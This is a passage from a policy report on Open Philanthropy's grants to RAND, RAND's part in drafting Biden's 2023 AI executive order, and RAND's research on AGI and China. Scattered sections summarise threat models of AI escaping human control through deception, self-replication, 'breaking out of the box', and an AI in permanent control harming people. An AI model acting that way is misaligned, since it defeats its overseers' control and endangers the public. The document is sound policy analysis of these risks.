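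The closest precedent is Eric Schmidt's philanthropy. Citing an earlier Politico report, Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, written for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, said that Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid Marc Aidinoff's salary while he worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he became chief of staff. Schmidt Futures had similar arrangements for other staff there, and the office's lawyers urged one official to withdraw from a fellowship it funded. Schmidt was then invested in several AI companies, including a defence contractor. Winters mainly criticised the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Schmidt had chaired, for pushing competition with China while giving only lip service to privacy. Evidently, a donor with no connection to effective altruism can put hawkish AI policy into government.

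Open Philanthropy was unusual in paying for the first fellows, several of the think tanks that hosted them and much of the research they could draw on in government. A nuclear engineer on Capitol Hill can turn to a professional society, but an AI fellow in 2022 had few sources of advice outside the organisations the foundation supported. Raji said in 2023 that critics who cared more about civil rights had nothing as well organised.

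Congress's shortage of expertise increases whatever effect the fellows have. When Open Philanthropy designed the programme, TechCongress had recently received seven offers for each fellow it selected, and about 100 congressional offices had competed for 30 fellows from the American Association for the Advancement of Science. As late as October 2026, Irwin could find no House member with a personal staffer who worked only on AI. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican on the China select committee, was the first to advertise for one. He was then sponsoring a bill to make AI companies keep the ability to shut down their models, as well as three export control bills. The press has not reported that a Horizon fellow persuaded him to sponsor any of these bills.

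## RAND and the 2023 executive order on AI

People who say that Open Philanthropy's money brought fears of an AI catastrophe into security policy mostly cite RAND as their example. RAND has done research for the American government for more than 75 years and manages four federally funded research centres on national and homeland security. Jason Matheny became its president in 2022, after founding CSET and working in the White House. In April 2023 Open Philanthropy began a series of gifts to RAND, and later that year RAND staff helped the White House draft Executive Order 14110, President Biden's order on AI. Unlike CSET, RAND was old and rich before these gifts, so they matter only if they changed what it did.

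### The gifts and the president's discretion

Between April 2023 and May 2025 Open Philanthropy made six gifts, and Matheny decided how RAND would spend each of them.

| Date | Amount | What Matheny used it for |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $5.5 million | A training programme in technology policy and a research fund on emerging technology and security |
| October 2023 | $10.5 million | The same two, RAND's graduate school and a new research centre on China |
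| April 2024 | $2.5 million | The training programme and the research fund |
| July 2024 | $5 million | Several initiatives on emerging technology |
| August 2024 | $6 million | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center |
| May 2025 | $2.5 million | The training programme, the graduate school, the China centre and the research fund |

The six grants total $32 million. Longterm Wiki's *RAND — AI Evaluation and Testing* (2026) lists a further $10 million over three years, from September 2025, for Canary, a RAND project that develops ways to test AI systems for dangerous capabilities. That money is for Canary specifically, whereas the earlier money was "to be spent at RAND President Jason Matheny's discretion", according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research (2024)*.

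Even general support normally passes through the recipient's ordinary budget. Here the money belonged to RAND, but Matheny chose how to use it, and Open Philanthropy's announcements simply reported his choices. Open Philanthropy said of the first gift that it was impressed with Matheny's work at IARPA, CSET and the White House. RAND was the second institution, after CSET, where it had backed him, and this is almost purely a case of a funder choosing a person rather than directing his work.

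The foundation could still have influenced how Matheny spent the money, since it classed all six gifts as work on the risks of advanced AI and he may have hoped for more. Yet Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)* records that Matheny spent part of the money on China studies in October 2023 and again in 2025. Open Philanthropy did not explain how a China centre would make AI safer. Either Matheny could spend as he liked, or he and the foundation regarded China as part of the same problem. A centre that studies China need not be hawkish, as CSET's work on Chinese AI spending had already shown.

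The gifts were small compared with RAND's income. ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND’s Legacy and Future* put yearly revenue at over $350 million about a year after Matheny took over, so the $16 million given in 2023 was less than 5% of it. Impala's profile *The RAND Corporation* puts revenue at $461.5 million for the 2024 filing year, and the $13.5 million given in 2024 was about 3% of that. The foundation was also not RAND's main source of philanthropy. RAND (2024) announced that a fundraising campaign had raised more than $466 million, which helped it create a division for global and emerging risks and 18 new centres, institutes and academic chairs.

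These percentages probably understate what the money could do. Much of RAND's income comes from government contracts, and a department that pays for a study usually sets the question. Matheny could use a gift to work on a question that no department had asked, or to train people for a field that hardly existed. Open Philanthropy was probably a very important donor to RAND's AI policy work, as opposed to RAND as a whole. The Technology and Security Policy Center also attracted a like-minded donor. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Technology and Security Policy Center* records $1 million in 2025 from the fund of Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who gives heavily to work on existential risk.

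### Politico's report and the unease among RAND staff

In December 2023 Brendan Bordelon of Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in writing Biden's order. He found that Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, and several colleagues had given the White House substantial written drafts, mainly for section 4, on safety and security. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, offering initial recommendations for some provisions. Matheny had claimed more in private. According to the Washington Examiner, he told an internal meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls and a key executive action" that the White House would announce the following week.

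Matheny's remark is awkward for both groups of critics because, in one sentence, he claimed some credit for both the best-known hawkish policy of the period and its best-known AI safety policy. The hawkish policy was the chip controls on China, which the Commerce Department tightened that same month. He was speaking to his own staff, and think-tank presidents tend to overstate their influence. But nobody at RAND denied that RAND had helped with the order, and the dispute is about how much.

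Bordelon also obtained a recording of a meeting at which RAND employees objected to the direction of its AI work. Some feared that RAND, having taken Open Philanthropy's money, had become a means of putting effective altruist ideas into policy. Bordelon explained the complaint a few days later to Schreckinger (2023), in *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy*, a Politico newsletter. He did not think it unusual that Matheny and Alstott had come straight from the White House and stayed close to it. People were worried, he said, because the two were linked to an ideological movement that had both money and ties to the leading AI companies. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* found that several people who wrote a RAND report on protecting AI models from theft, including Matheny and Alstott, had strong connections to the movement.

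RAND said that Open Philanthropy's funding did not influence the substance of its recommendations. Bordelon partly accepted this, as he understood that the foundation often attached few conditions beyond the area it wanted people to work on. But he thought the volume of money did harm by making it hard to find anyone in Washington willing to criticise the focus on existential risk on the record. He said that think tanks "across the board" were saying the same thing, and that researchers who expected AI to be an ordinary technology with ordinary setbacks got little money or attention.

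He describes attention being steered, which is a plausible account of how a field narrows. But the echo chamber was less complete than he suggested. CSET, which had taken far more of the foundation's money than RAND had, wrote about AI safety mostly as a problem of reliability. In the interview, he gave no example of a RAND recommendation that changed to please a donor.

The dates also count against the idea that the gifts simply bought influence over the order. Only the first of the six, $5.5 million, clearly came before the drafting, because the second arrived in the month that Biden signed the order. Matheny had testified to a Senate committee about AI on 8 March, before either gift (Matheny 2023, *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). His and Alstott's former White House colleagues would probably have consulted them wherever they worked. The gifts may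 have paid for research or staff that improved their drafts, but they did not get Matheny and Alstott access to the White House.

The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* made the charge more strongly, describing the order, RAND's funding and the government's new AI Safety Institute as parts of a pattern of influence by effective altruists. The institute is in one respect a better example than the order, because its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, was known for his high estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe.

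### Senator Cruz's letter

On 13 September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding that he explain RAND's part in the order. The letter is mostly about speech (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz argued that the administration was using vague AI "harms" as a pretext for censorship, as he thought it had done with social media, and he pointed to government contracts under which RAND had studied disinformation. He said little about extinction and nothing about China. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, he asked RAND for, among other things, a list of its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023 and all the research it had given the government since January 2021.

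He was right that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023, but wrong to call the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning Anthropic and OpenAI. Its money comes mainly from Moskovitz and Tuna. He also described Matheny as a member of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps to choose Anthropic's board, although VentureBeat had reported nine months earlier that Matheny's term would finish at the end of 2023. The seat was a fair concern during the drafting, because Matheny then held a formal role at a company that the order would affect.

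Cruz's most specific claim was that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations that a senior RAND official had given Congress. The official, Alstott, testified on 19 September 2023, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The testimony and the order are both public, so readers can check the claim.

### What section 4 required

The Federal Register published the order as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A president can instruct federal agencies as he likes, but he needs an existing law to compel private companies. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to let the Commerce Department demand information from AI developers, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to cover foreign customers of American cloud companies, which rent out computing power.

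Section 4.2 set three reporting requirements. Developers of the most powerful models had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the finished model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), how they protected those weights, and what happened when testers tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. Cloud companies would have to report foreign customers who trained large models that might be useful for cyberattacks, and make their foreign resellers check customers' identities. The rules for cloud companies needed a further regulation, which the Commerce Department had to propose within 90 days.

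Biden set interim thresholds for all three. A model counted if training it took more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), or more than 10^23 if it was trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. A cluster counted if its machines were in one data centre, were connected at more than 100 gigabits a second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations a second. The cloud rule combined the large-model and cluster thresholds.

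Running at full speed, a cluster exactly at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would take 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days, to perform the 10^26 operations at which a model became reportable. No real cluster runs at its theoretical maximum, and at a third of that speed training would take about five weeks. The government would therefore know of every cluster in the country that could train a reportable model within a month or two.

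The biological threshold does not match the cluster threshold in the same way. The same cluster would reach 10^23 operations in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A cluster a thousand times smaller, which nobody had to report, could do it in 11.6 days, so the government would depend on developers of biological models to come forward.

Alstott told the senators that 10^26 operations was several times more than anyone had used to train an AI system, so the general threshold probably covered no finished model when Biden signed the order. But the duty also applied to any company "demonstrating an intent" to develop a model above it.

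### The testimony and the order side by side

Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, made six recommendations. Four concern AI and two concern gene synthesis, or making DNA to order, which a terrorist might use to build a virus.

| What Alstott recommended | What section 4 did |
|---|---|
| Owners of clusters with more than about 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and identify anyone who runs a very large computation | Owners report the largest clusters; cloud companies identify foreign customers only; no security standard for clusters |
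| Developers of models above 10^26 operations must protect them against theft and leaks | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they have; no minimum |
| Independent assessors examine these models before, during and after training, and unsafe ones wait | Developers report their own test results; no outside approval |
| Companies and government get a legal safe harbour for sharing safety problems | No such safe harbour |
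| Gene synthesis companies and makers of synthesis machines check who their customers are | A framework encourages customer checks; researchers with federal funding must buy from suppliers that follow it |
| Suppliers screen synthetic genetic material above a set length, such as 50 base pairs, for dangerous sequences | The same framework covers this screening, and the Department of Homeland Security tests how well it works; no set length |

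Section 4 covers five of the six subjects but adopts none of the recommendations in full. Cruz's claim is fair about the topics but wrong about the content. The biggest difference is in the third row. Alstott compared his proposal to the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches, which amount to a licensing system. The order let companies release any model as long as they submitted their test results. Alstott also thought that nobody could stop a model from spreading once it was published, but on that subject the order called only for a public consultation and a report.

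The order was looser on clusters too. An Nvidia H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second in typical training. Ten thousand of them perform about 10^19, a tenth of the order's threshold, so many of the clusters that worried Alstott would have fallen below it.

Still, Alstott's testimony and the executive order are too similar for it to be chance. Both set a threshold of 10^26 operations, and both combine rules for the largest AI models with screening of synthetic DNA, which few other people in Washington thought of as one package. This supports Politico's account that RAND helped draft the order. It does not show that the testimony persuaded the White House, because Alstott was probably already helping to write the order by then and may have been telling Congress what he was telling the administration.

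Muehlhauser, who recommended most of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, published his list of policy ideas in the month of the first gift, and several of the ideas resemble Alstott's. Critics can reasonably point to this overlap, but Muehlhauser, Matheny and Alstott had been reading and talking to the same people for years, and a shared outlook would produce it without any instruction.

### Loss of control, weapons and China

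Two phrases in the order concern loss of control, the fear most closely associated with effective altruism. The first is in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model", the type of model that developers had to report. Biden defined it as a large, general model that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The last of his three examples was a model that could escape human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". The second phrase is in section 4.2, which asked developers to report tests of whether a model could replicate or spread itself.

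Few American policy documents had treated an AI's own behaviour as a danger to the state, so the definition is probably the clearest example of the movement's ideas in federal policy. The second phrase may instead come from a promise that seven leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023 to test their models for, among other things, the ability to copy themselves. In his testimony, Alstott came close to discussing an AI's own behaviour as a danger only once, when he listed "progressively more general intelligence" beside biological, cyber and nuclear weapons among the things that AI might help to spread.

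The order gave weapons far more space. The first two examples in its definition were a model that helps amateurs make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and one that finds and exploits software flaws. Section 4.1 required the Energy Department to build tools for testing whether models could produce nuclear, chemical or biological threats. All of section 4.4 was about such weapons, with an emphasis on biology, and section 4.7 required checks on whether publishing federal data might help someone make them.

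This was also RAND's main concern. Alstott told the senators that existing models could already help terrorists plan and carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics, and that without safeguards a lone attacker would one day be able to kill millions. He cited no experiment for the first claim, which was contentious. Effective altruists have worried about engineered pandemics for years, but so have the Pentagon and the health department, and the order required officials to build on the government's existing guidance on DNA screening. A security official with no interest in AGI could have supported nearly all of it. Supporting the reporting threshold required a different outlook, because it was meant for models that did not exist yet.

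Section 4 of the order does not name China. The cloud clauses are the most relevant to it, because a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still rent them from an American data centre. Under the order the government would learn of large training runs by such customers but would not forbid them. Requiring developers to report how they guarded their models' weights was also a way to find weaknesses that foreign spies might use. Section 4.8 asked for a national security memorandum on AI that would cover, among other things, its use by adversaries.

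None of this amounts to a race, and elsewhere Biden committed the government to promoting AI safety with other nations, "including our competitors". Alstott also wanted Washington to "communicate responsibly with our competitors". The export controls that Matheny mentioned at the same time are a better place to look for hawkishness in RAND's influence.

### After January 2025

Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, according to the notes to federal law on CustomsMobile. A few days later he told his advisers to write a strategy for "global AI dominance" and to undo what agencies had done under Biden's order, as AIP's *Week of Jan 27 2025* (2025) reports.

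The Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent reporting rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), on 11 September 2024, two days before Cruz wrote to Matheny. The rule would have required quarterly reports, according to *BIS proposes new reporting requirements for advanced AI models and computing clusters*, a summary by the law firm Steptoe. The bureau never made it final, so the part of the order that owed most to RAND, and that most alarmed Cruz, lasted less than fifteen months.

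Revoking the order did not abolish the AI Safety Institute. Fortune (2025) described the institute as effectively finished after reports in February 2025 that the administration would dismiss up to 500 people at its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology. But the government kept a centre for testing advanced AI in the Commerce Department. The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and in the autumn of 2026 the White House asked its officials to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

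By then the Trump administration had moved part of the way back towards Biden's AI policies, and in May 2026 Fortune (2026) described it as close to adopting many of them. Later that month Trump dropped a planned order after lobbying by David Sacks and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). The government still restricted access to Anthropic's models on national security grounds that the Brennan Center criticised as vague. On 29 September, in the same month that the Pentagon was posting slogans against effective altruism, the White House announced an order on "super intelligence" and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the accord as an alternative to regulation.

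Officials who despised the movement had thus taken up very powerful AI for their own reasons, so some federal oversight would probably have come without Open Philanthropy. But they did so nearly three years after Biden's order, when the models were far more capable and the dangers easier to see. RAND's drafts had brought the subject into federal policy when the order's largest threshold still covered only models that nobody had built.

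## What RAND published on AGI, extinction and China

RAND's drafts for the White House were private, but it publishes most of its research, so outsiders can check that research for the biases critics allege. If Open Philanthropy's money steered RAND towards fear of catastrophe, the studies donors paid for should rate AI as more dangerous than RAND's other work does. If the money steered RAND towards hawkishness, those studies should mostly call for beating China or cutting it off from technology.

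### How RAND discloses its donors

RAND did much of its AI research in the Technology and Security Policy Center, which received all of Open Philanthropy's August 2024 gift. On 1 October 2025, RAND merged that center with the Meselson Center, which worked on biological threats, to form the Center on AI, Security, and Technology. A separate Center for the Geopolitics of AGI studies what AGI would mean for national security.

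*Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight* (Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda, 2025), a working paper on electricity for AI, has a funding note typical of the first centre's papers. RAND's staff began the project on their own initiative. The centre paid for it from operating income and from gifts made or recommended by ten donors, including Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures, Jaan Tallinn and two organisations close to effective altruism, Longview and Founders Pledge. According to the note, donors "have no influence over research findings or recommendations".

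That promise covers findings and recommendations but not the choice of subjects or the hiring of researchers, where a donor's influence is hardest to see. The note also gives no amounts and does not link any gift to a particular paper. The questions here come from RAND's staff, whom donors help to pay, rather than from a government client, so the staff's own interests matter more. Even if RAND keeps its promise strictly, donors could still influence which subjects it studies and whom it hires.

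RAND as a whole depends far more on the government. RAND's *How We're Funded* gives revenue of $469.7 million for the 2025 fiscal year. Foundations and other donors supplied $91.4 million (19%). The Army, the Air Force and other national security agencies supplied $184.9 million (39%), and the Department of Homeland Security another 12%. RAND lists Coefficient Giving among the donors of unrestricted gifts, whereas Tallinn gave for a specified purpose. The AI centre is unusual within RAND because, according to RAND, donors support much of its research.

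RAND's *Philanthropically Supported Research* lists 694 such publications, but that total is not limited to AI. Many of the AI papers discuss AGI and China together, so their conclusions are a better guide than a count of titles by theme.

### Whether AI could cause human extinction

In 2025, two years after the gifts began, Michael Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND published a study of whether AI could kill every human being. They considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, which is deliberate damage to the climate. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, they concluded that AI was unlikely to do this on its own, but could cause great devastation if someone programmed it to, gave it access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

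Vermeer explained his reasoning in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* People are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so killing everyone is much harder than killing nearly everyone. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of the world's population would leave about 800,000 people alive. He wrote that pandemics and nuclear war seemed to him more tangible concerns than "AI doom", but he and his colleagues put their scepticism aside for the study and did not rule out extinction.

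The Existential Risk Observatory replied in *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* that an AI already in control would not need a single devastating weapon. Past genocides show that whoever controls a population can kill it with simple technology, and an AI in permanent control could take as long as it liked. The objection to the study's design is fair because Vermeer tested weapons against people who were still free to resist. Permanent loss of control would also be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died. But the objection assumes that an AI could take control, which is the most disputed step.

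The study weakens the case for the belief most often attributed to the funder, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that donors were paying for alarming research. But Vermeer did not dismiss the danger. Longterm Wiki's *RAND Corporation* page lists his November 2025 paper, *Evaluating Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, on how governments could respond to an AI that had escaped human control.

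### Five problems and the idea of a race

Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's division for global and emerging risks, wrote a paper with Joel Predd in February 2025 on what AGI would mean for national security. The following month, he presented its argument to a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (Mitre, 2025). He asked senators to imagine a company announcing a model that could do the work of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. The table lists his five problems alongside the people who were already worried about them.

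| What AGI might cause | Mitre's example | Who already worried about it |
|---|---|---|
| A decisive new weapon | A first strike that exploits weaknesses in an enemy's cyber defences | People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage |
| A shift in the balance of power | Military advantage moves between forces that hide and forces that search for them | Conventional defence strategists |
| Help for amateurs in making weapons | A "malicious mentor" that explains each step | Biosecurity specialists, including effective altruists |
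| An AI that acts independently | An expert programming system that "breaks out of the box" and acts across the internet | People who fear loss of control |
| Instability on the way to AGI | A contest like the nuclear arms race that starts a conflict | Critics of race framing |

Mitre and Predd reached these conclusions by reasoning, without experiments or forecasts, and Mitre gave no probabilities. He therefore supported the funder's concern about loss of control and the hawks' concern only by calling both possible. He also treated the race itself as a danger.

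His advice focused more on competition than his list did. He wanted the government to look for "potential pathways to a wonder weapon" and to give military operators enough computing power to experiment with AI. A funder worried mainly about moving too fast on AI would be uncomfortable with that. He also wanted officials to plan for a loss of control over AI and for a technological surprise that put China ahead.

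Other RAND researchers have criticized the idea of a race to AGI. *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race*, a RAND paper that donors helped to fund, argues that security officials are wrong to expect a short race that ends when one country achieves AGI. It instead describes a long competition to spread AI through the economy, and says the United States needs a national plan for doing so. The paper contradicts the theory behind the October 2022 chip controls, at least in the form its most committed supporters held, but it still takes competition with China for granted.

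RAND researchers have also published doubts about the link between AI and war. Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Mitre and Lily Hoak described six ways AI might contribute to a war, including an attack by a country that feared its rival was about to gain a large advantage. According to a summary by RAND, they thought a major war unlikely because leaders usually manage crises and nuclear weapons still deter aggression. In an August 2025 paper, according to RAND, other researchers there concluded that some cooperation would leave both the United States and China better placed to avoid a conflict over AGI, but that such cooperation would require a deliberate diplomatic effort.

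The foundation's grantees have disagreed over deterrence. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed a doctrine called mutual assured AI malfunction with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Great powers would deter each other from racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Open Philanthropy had funded Hendrycks's centre as well as RAND.

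A RAND researcher rejected the doctrine in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. The paper argued that neither country could hit hundreds of targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat was not credible. Intelligence about a rival's progress would be too poor to justify starting a war, and there was no obvious point at which to attack. A country that reached superintelligence first could also prevent the strike. The paper thus used familiar deterrence arguments to oppose a plan that combined fear of AI with hostility to China.

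### Model weights, chips and electricity

RAND's work on model weights appeals both to China hawks and to people worried about existential risk. In 2024 Sella Nevo, who now directs the Center on AI, Security, and Technology, led a study of how to protect the weights of the most advanced models from theft. The researchers identified 38 kinds of attack and described five levels of security, each designed to resist a stronger attacker, from amateurs up to the best-equipped states. They concluded that AI companies could not yet resist the strongest states and would need years and government help to do so.

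China hawks want such protection because Chinese intelligence is the obvious thief, while people worried about catastrophe want it because nobody can recall stolen weights and a thief can remove a model's safeguards. The study supports both views but does not depend on either, and a company might want the same protection for purely commercial reasons.

The chip research is closer to hawkishness. RAND describes part of the centre's work as finding how compute can serve "as an instrument of AI policy". The best-known author on chips was Lennart Heim, who had worked on compute governance at GovAI before he joined RAND. In January 2025 he analysed the AI diffusion rule, which the Trump administration later withdrew. The rule let close allies buy chips fairly freely, set limits for a large middle group of countries, and let countries such as China buy almost none. Heim explained how it might keep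 the most powerful AI computing in American and allied hands, but warned that buyers in the middle group might turn to other suppliers.

In the same month Heim argued that DeepSeek's strong model did not prove that the chip controls had failed, because DeepSeek had bought many of its chips before the government tightened the rules and a shortage of computing power takes time to show. He was defending a policy that critics associate with the funder, but he had made a career of compute research before any gift to RAND could influence him, so it looks as if he was chosen for his existing work rather than swayed by the money.

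Not all of RAND's work defended the export controls. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* examined how the two countries use open models, which anyone can download and adapt, to gain influence abroad. According to CSET, it recommended stronger American support for open models and "a recalibration of export controls". The recommendations were still meant to counter China. A dangerous model cannot be withdrawn once it has been openly released, a problem that Jeff Alstott had raised with the Senate in 2023.

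RAND's work on China's industrial policy gives reasons both to worry about China and to doubt that it is racing towards AGI. In 2025 Kyle Chan and colleagues described Beijing's support for AI across chips, data centres, research, talent and applications. They expected this support to speed up China's progress, although private companies were doing much of the work and some of the state's money would be wasted. Chan, now at Brookings, later told the AI newsletter Transformer for its article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* that Chinese developers compete mainly on efficiency, adoption and physical applications.

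The least expected research the donors funded was on electricity. Kalra and colleagues asked whether the American lead in AI could survive a power shortage, and compared state-led building projects in China and Saudi Arabia with American ones. China finished a 1,287-mile transmission line in under three years, while a 732-mile line in the western United States took more than fifteen years to get from proposal to groundbreaking. They concluded that analysts who rely on market data will underestimate what centralised governments can build. They chose a few well-documented projects, so the comparison illustrates the point but doesn't measure how typical such differences are.

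Another RAND team, according to the same newsletter, found 66 barriers to expanding the American grid and proposed reforms that could free between 92 and 297 gigawatts by 2030 and help meet AI's demand for power. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended most of Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND, had opposed subsidies for chip factories because they might bring dangerous AI closer. The same reasoning applies to power for data centres, so the donors' money helped to pay for advice that contradicts his caution. Either he did not control the research, or he and his colleagues had come to accept faster American development for the sake of a lead.

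### The entente strategy

The entente strategy would combine a technological lead over China with an offer to share the benefits of AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made it famous in 2024 and set out how it would work in *Machines of Loving Grace*. According to Transformer, he credited it to a RAND draft. That draft may have had a different emphasis.

A coalition of democracies would first gain a clear advantage in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and the machines that make them. Its members would then use AI to achieve military superiority, which Amodei called the stick. The carrot would be a share in AI's benefits for any country that supported the coalition's plan to promote democracy. He compared this with Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that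 offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated and would eventually do better to give up the contest and accept the same offer.

Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. In this passage he wanted the lead because he feared that authoritarian states would use AI for surveillance, propaganda and conquest, not to gain time for safety research. Holden Karnofsky had earlier given a cautious reason for wanting a lead, that the leader would have room to slow down, whereas Amodei's coalition would be "scaling quickly".

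The offer of access makes the plan more than denial, but the cooperation is narrow, because China would receive the benefits only after conceding the contest and on the coalition's terms. The plan works only if the coalition can control the AI it builds and China prefers the offer to racing harder or attacking. RAND's own staff have since described how the strategy might go wrong through an attack, in Mitre's fifth problem and in the war study by Burdette and his colleagues, though Burdette's group thought a major war unlikely.

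Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT who campaigns for limits on AI, attacked the strategy in *The Hopium Wars*. He reported that some people privately called it "hegemony" or "crush China". His main objection was that if the United States and China raced to build AGI, even the winner would lose control of it. If he is right, a lead has no value even to an American nationalist. Amodei's position depends on the opposite assumption, that the leading companies can make AGI obey them. The two men disagree about China almost entirely because they disagree about this technical question.

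RAND has published research close to the strategy's first step. *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China*, written with donors' support, called for the United States to work closely with Japan so that China would not dominate what might be the most consequential technology in history. *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025) made a similar case for South Korea and pointed to its influence over the AI supply chain. Both papers are conventional alliance strategy that a Washington analyst could have written about shipbuilding or 5G, so it is difficult to credit effective altruism with the idea.

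Amodei still holds both concerns. In a later essay he called for a democratic coalition that shares supply chains and keeps chips from its adversaries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* compared this proposal to Cold War thinking. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency was no longer enough and that AI needed binding rules like those for cars, aircraft and drugs. His position combines nearly everything that the two groups of critics blame on Open Philanthropy's money, but the money cannot be the source of his views, because he worked on AI safety at OpenAI before he ran a company in which Dustin Moskovitz invested.

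### The research of 2026

By 2026 RAND's work on AGI had moved further towards preventing disaster, though it was still usually framed around China. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, proposed preparing for AGI whatever course it takes, without trying to win the race or to slow it. The government would make the AI industry more resilient and develop defences against rivals' AI weapons. This strategy puts off the question of whether to develop AGI faster, which divides hawks from advocates of caution.

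In *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) tried to bring the same camps together around preserving human agency and keeping relations between rivals stable enough to protect it. These aims are compatible with the funder's stated concerns and don't require denying China anything.

RAND has described the contest to develop AGI as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country rushes ahead for fear that the other will, although both would be better off with restraint. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) used game theory to add the risks of misuse, of AI that pursues the wrong aims and of the spread of dangerous systems, and found that these risks could create conditions for cooperation.

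For example, suppose a country gains 10 by rushing, whatever its rival does, but rushing adds a 5% chance of a disaster that would mean a loss of 300. The expected loss is 15, so restraint is better even for a selfish government. With a 2% chance, the expected loss is only 6, and the country rushes. A belief in catastrophic risk can therefore lead to a less hawkish policy, provided governments accept the estimate and each thinks its own restraint lowers the danger.

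Jackson (2026) wrote *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* for readers who care only about winning. He defined the prize as the gains from AI minus the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a country that handles accidents well can beat a faster rival. He relied on the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that accidents are normal in complex technologies. Jackson's case for safety resembles the one Open Philanthropy's staff made when they recommended the first grant to CSET, but he made it in terms of competition.

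In *The Strategist's Dilemma*, the philosopher Beba Cibralic (2026) examined a conflict that underlies all this work, using a distinction from Thomas Nagel. Some reasons apply to everyone, such as the reason to reduce suffering, while others depend on a person's role, such as an official's duty to his own citizens. Effective altruism relies mostly on the first kind and national security work mostly on the second. An analyst who fears human extinction and also advises the American government has both kinds of reasons, and they can support different policies on China.

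Officials and outside experts have also worked through these dilemmas in RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, which simulate a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers during a crisis. RAND has run hundreds of these simulations for policymakers, executives, academics and foreign partners, according to its *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*. The exercises may influence Washington more than the papers do, because participants practise treating AGI as something they will have to manage.

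Work on China continued in the same months. RAND's *The Center on AI, Security, and Technology* lists an August 2026 wargame about AI in a future conflict between the United States and China, and an October comparison of how well each country spreads new technology. RAND published a report on American strategy for superintelligence between those two publications.

### RAND before the gifts and RAND's government work

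RAND studied AI and China long before the gifts began in April 2023, so philanthropy did not have to introduce competition with China as a subject. RAND says it has assessed the technology of America's adversaries for the Pentagon since well before 2000, and has concentrated on China in recent years. The Pentagon also paid RAND to compare American and Chinese military technology, as Congress had required in a 2022 defence law. RAND lists the technologies as directed energy, hypersonics, biotechnology, quantum science and cyberspace.

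AGI does look like a new subject for RAND. One example is Edward Geist, a specialist in nuclear strategy who worked there throughout. RAND's page *Edward Geist* lists publications from 2022 and 2023 on proxy wars, 5G, the size of America's nuclear forces, and technology's effect on deterrence. He was already writing about AI, but as a factor in nuclear war. By 2026 he was a co-author of Predd's paper on AGI strategy. RAND now has a centre for that subject, which it funds from operating income and gifts.

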